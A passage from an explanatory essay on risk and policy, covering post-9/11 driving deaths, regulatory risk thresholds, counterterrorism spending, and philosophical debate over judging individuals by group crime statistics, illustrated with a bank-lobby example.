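McConnell applied the law on how agencies must explain their decisions. He didn't rule on how dangerous anyone was, and the case didn't cover the restrictions on entry. But an agency that gives two sentences to the harms of its policy hasn't worked out whether the benefits are greater. The government appealed. Espinoza Jaen (2026) explains in *District Court Strikes Down Four USCIS Policies* that an appeals court let the reviews of old approvals resume in August, while a second judge, in California, ordered the agency to keep deciding the frozen applications.

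### When avoiding one danger creates another

After 9/11 many Americans drove instead of flying. In a 2004 paper, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared road deaths in the last three months of 2001 with the same months of the previous five years. He estimated that about 350 more people had died than expected, more than the 246 passengers and crew killed on the four hijacked planes. In 2006 he extended the comparison to a full year and estimated about 1,500 extra deaths.

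Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan calculated in 2003 that driving the length of a typical flight was about 65 times as likely to kill a traveller as flying it. The two would be equally dangerous only if a disaster on the scale of 9/11 happened about once a month. People had good reason to be afraid in the weeks after the attacks, but driving instead of flying made sense only if they expected hijackings on that scale almost every month.

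Gigerenzer's number has had serious critics. Jenny Su and colleagues argued in 2009 that people nationwide hadn't driven significantly more. They found a rise in fatal crashes only in the Northeast, near the attacks, along with more citations for alcohol and drugs, and concluded that stress had made people drive worse. Alejandro López-Rousseau found that after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, people in Spain took fewer trains but didn't drive more, and road deaths didn't rise.

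Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon supported Gigerenzer's account in 2009. After allowing for weather and existing trends, they estimated that as many as 2,300 road deaths could be due to the attacks. In 2012, Gigerenzer and Wolfgang Gaissmaier replied to the stress explanation with state-by-state figures. Driving rose most in states near New York and in those with more highways, and deaths rose most where driving did.

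It is hard to estimate exactly how many people died because of avoiding planes after 9/11. About 43,000 Americans died on the roads each year, and an extra 1,500 is only 3.5% of that, so a small error in the number expected without 9/11 changes the estimate a lot. Some of the extra deaths probably came from stress. Still, it is very likely that hundreds of people died because they, or somebody driving near them, were avoiding a plane.

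So the rule's harms have to include the danger of the alternative. If the boy in Perth plays in the street instead of the neighbour's yard, his mother has moved him from a tiny danger to a larger one.

### Which risks regulators tolerate

Working out costs and benefits for every hazard takes time, so regulators often use rough thresholds. Schneier, in *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1*, quotes a 2010 article in which Mueller and Stewart describe the practice in several developed countries. Regulators generally call a yearly risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000, or in some cases 1 in 100,000. They call it acceptable below 1 in a million, or in some cases 1 in 2 million. They treat risks between those levels as tolerable, and worth reducing if that is fairly cheap.

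| Risk | Chance of death in a year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| American, traffic accident | 1 in 8,000 | unacceptable |
| Jewish Australian, attack like Bondi every ten years | 1 in 78,000 | tolerable or unacceptable |
| American Muslim, killed for being Muslim, 2016 | 1 in a million | borderline acceptable |
| American, any terrorist, since 1975 | 1 in 4 million | acceptable |
| American, terrorist from the 19 countries | 1 in 2 billion | acceptable |

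For terrorism in the United States and Canada to reach 1 in 100,000, deaths would have to rise 35-fold, which would mean an attack like 9/11 at least once a year. A reader of Schneier's site pointed out that traffic is already in the "unacceptable" range, yet the roads remain open. This is a fair criticism of the label, because the thresholds don't account for the benefits a society gets from accepting a risk. They can help people decide which dangers deserve attention, but not whether to ban something.

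#### Harm beyond the deaths

Many people think that a count of deaths misses most of what is wrong with terrorism. A bathtub drowning is a tragedy for one family, while a massacre in a mosque also frightens Muslims across the country, as the attackers intend, and may provoke revenge. After the Bondi attack, both Jewish and Muslim Australians had new reasons to be afraid. Attacks on politicians can drive people out of public life. 9/11 led to two wars that killed many times more people than the hijackers did.

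Regulators already accept part of this argument. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, has a separate limit for accidents that could kill 50 or more people at once. Like people who dread such events, it treats one disaster as more serious than fifty separate deaths.

Mueller and Stewart reply that their conclusion holds when they count economic damage as well as deaths. In his 2022 chapter, Mueller calculated that, with the wider losses included, the extra American spending on domestic security since 9/11 would be worthwhile only if it prevented an attack like 9/11 about every three years. They would also say that the wars and much of the lost trust came from how people responded to the attacks, so exaggerating the danger makes those harms worse.

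That reply is only partly convincing. A government can't order the public to stay calm, so if it can foresee a damaging reaction to an attack, it should count that reaction as part of the harm. But the extra harm has to be large enough to justify the spending. Mueller found that, counting deaths alone, domestic counterterrorism spending would have to save about 4,800 lives a year to be justified, while terrorists have killed about 12 or 13 people a year since 9/11. Suppose the spending prevents nine deaths for every one that still happens, or about 110 a year. Each killing, including its wider effects, would then have to do as much harm as about 43 ordinary deaths. That could be true of a massacre that starts a war, but it is hard to believe of most terrorist killings, which few people outside the area remember a year later.

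The objection supports protecting the people whom attackers want to frighten much more strongly than it supports measures against the groups that attackers happen to come from. Those measures do the same kind of wider harm, because many innocent people learn from them that their country regards them as a threat.

### Acting on a true statistic

Some groups have a higher rate of violence than others. American Muslims were about 43 times as likely as other Americans to commit a terrorist killing from 2011 to 2015, and Black Americans were 7.7 times as likely as white Americans to kill somebody in 2019. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether it is wrong to judge an individual by such figures, even if they are correct.

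Suppose a woman is taking money from a cash machine in a bank lobby late at night when a Black man whom she doesn't know comes in. By the 2019 homicide figures, the chance that a random Black stranger will kill in a single encounter is about 1 in 150 million, compared with 1 in 1.2 billion for a white stranger. Suppose that the danger is 100 times greater in an empty lobby at night. Leaving at once is then worth

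$15 million × 100 ÷ 150 million = $10

if he is Black, and $1.25 if he is white. (Robbery would raise both figures.) If leaving is worth less than $1.25 of trouble to her, she should leave whoever comes in. If it is more than $10 of trouble, she should stay whoever comes in. His race changes the decision only in between.

#### Armour's intelligent Bayesian

In a 1994 article in the *Stanford Law Review*, the law professor Jody Armour used the name "Intelligent Bayesian" for someone who claims to have no prejudice and to be following the crime figures. He was writing about defendants who had shot a Black man by mistake and told the court that his race had made their fear reasonable.

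One of his answers is that the Bayesian leaves out the harm to innocent people. The man in the lobby is harmless in all but about one of 1.5 million such meetings. If he comes close to 20 strangers a day and one in ten visibly avoids him, this happens twice a day for life. Armour calls such burdens a "Black tax". If each humiliation is as bad for him as losing even $10, the woman shouldn't leave in a way he will notice.

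Armour also doubts that people can use the figure accurately, because a stereotype affects what they see as well as what they expect. In a 1976 experiment by Birt Duncan, white students watched one man shove another during an argument. Of those who saw a Black man shove a white man, 75% called it violent, compared with 17% of those who saw a white man shove a Black man. The woman in the lobby might therefore count the man's race twice, once as a statistic and again when she decides that he looks threatening.

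These arguments are decisive against shooting him. The rule for drastic acts is to treat somebody as an attacker only if

probability that he is one > harm of a mistaken act ÷ (harm of a mistaken act + harm of mistakenly doing nothing)

If killing an innocent man is as bad as being killed, killing him in self-defense is justified only if the chance that he is a killer is above 50%, and that chance is about 1 in 1.5 million. The arguments against finishing a cash withdrawal slightly faster are much weaker, since he won't notice.

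#### Gendler's dilemma

The philosopher Tamar Gendler argued in *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias* (2011) that people in a racially divided society lose something whatever they do. They can remain ignorant of how crime or poverty differs between groups, or they can learn these facts and have the associations come to mind automatically, which distorts their judgment and takes effort to control. On her view, being fair to individuals can conflict with knowing everything relevant.

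The woman in the lobby would lose very little by never having learned the crime figure. It is worth at most $8.75 to her, the difference between $10 and $1.25, and only on the rare night when the trouble of leaving falls between those amounts. In a daytime encounter it is worth about nine cents. But she will carry the association into shops, job interviews and her children's school.

People who need the figures for other work do face the dilemma. City officials have to know which neighbourhoods have the most killings so they can send more ambulances there and offer more help to the young men, but they then have to make an effort not to apply the statistics to each person they meet.

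#### Whether a belief can wrong somebody

The philosopher Rima Basu goes further than Armour and argues that a belief can wrong a person even if nobody acts on it. In an example she uses with Mark Schroeder, a man who has been sober for months comes home smelling of wine that somebody spilled on him, and his wife concludes that he has been drinking. The wife's evidence is good, but he may feel she owes him an apology for what she thought. Basu thinks people owe it to each other not to treat anyone simply as an object to predict, and that judging somebody by a racial statistic does that.

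In the lobby case, this argument is persuasive if the woman believes that the man is dangerous. It is less persuasive if she believes only that his chance of killing her is 1 in 1.5 million. That belief is true and describes him as almost certainly harmless, so it is hard to see what he could ask her to apologise for. Many philosophers also doubt that anybody can owe another person a belief, because people can't choose beliefs the way they choose actions. Basu can reply that people have some control over their beliefs, since they can look for more evidence or hold back from a conclusion.

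Renée Jorgensen Bolinger's argument in a 2020 *Synthese* article avoids that problem. She distinguishes assigning a probability to a claim from accepting it, which means treating it as true when deciding what to do. The woman may give the statistic its proper weight when estimating how likely the man is to be a robber, but it does not justify accepting that he is one. Mistakenly accepting claims like this repeatedly harms the same people, so they require stronger evidence than harmless claims do.

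On Bolinger's view, the woman in the lobby may stay alert but may not call the police. If a mistaken call does the man a thousandth of the harm that a killing does, the probability of his being a killer would have to be about 0.1% to justify calling, which is 1,500 times the chance that he is one. If he pulls out a knife, she has evidence about him in particular and should act on it immediately. This view seems about right, but it allows his race to have some effect on how alert she is, and critics of profiling may think even that is too much.

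#### The reply that only evidence matters

Other philosophers, known as evidentialists, think that whether a belief is justified depends only on the evidence, not on morality or anyone's feelings. Georgi Gardiner defended a version of this view in 2018, arguing that racist beliefs usually fail by ordinary standards of evidence, so special moral standards are unnecessary. A statistic about a group supports a claim about how likely something is, and someone who uses it to form an outright belief about one person has gone beyond the evidence.

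An evidentialist would tell the woman in the lobby to believe that the man's chance of killing her is 1 in 1.5 million, and that this is about eight times the chance for a white stranger. Both figures are true, but the chance is too small to justify believing that he is dangerous. Evidentialists can still agree with Armour that she shouldn't hurt him for a tiny benefit, because that is a question about action rather than belief.

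For violence, the two sides recommend nearly the same beliefs, because the rates are so low. They disagree only when a group statistic is strong enough to make something about a person very likely. Gendler's example is closer to such a case. In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin gave a dinner at his club in Washington the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the Black men in the building probably worked there, so Basu and Bolinger can say that she wronged him even though her assumption was likely to be true. Gardiner's side can answer that she had evidence against it because, as Franklin told her, all the club's attendants were in uniform and he wasn't.
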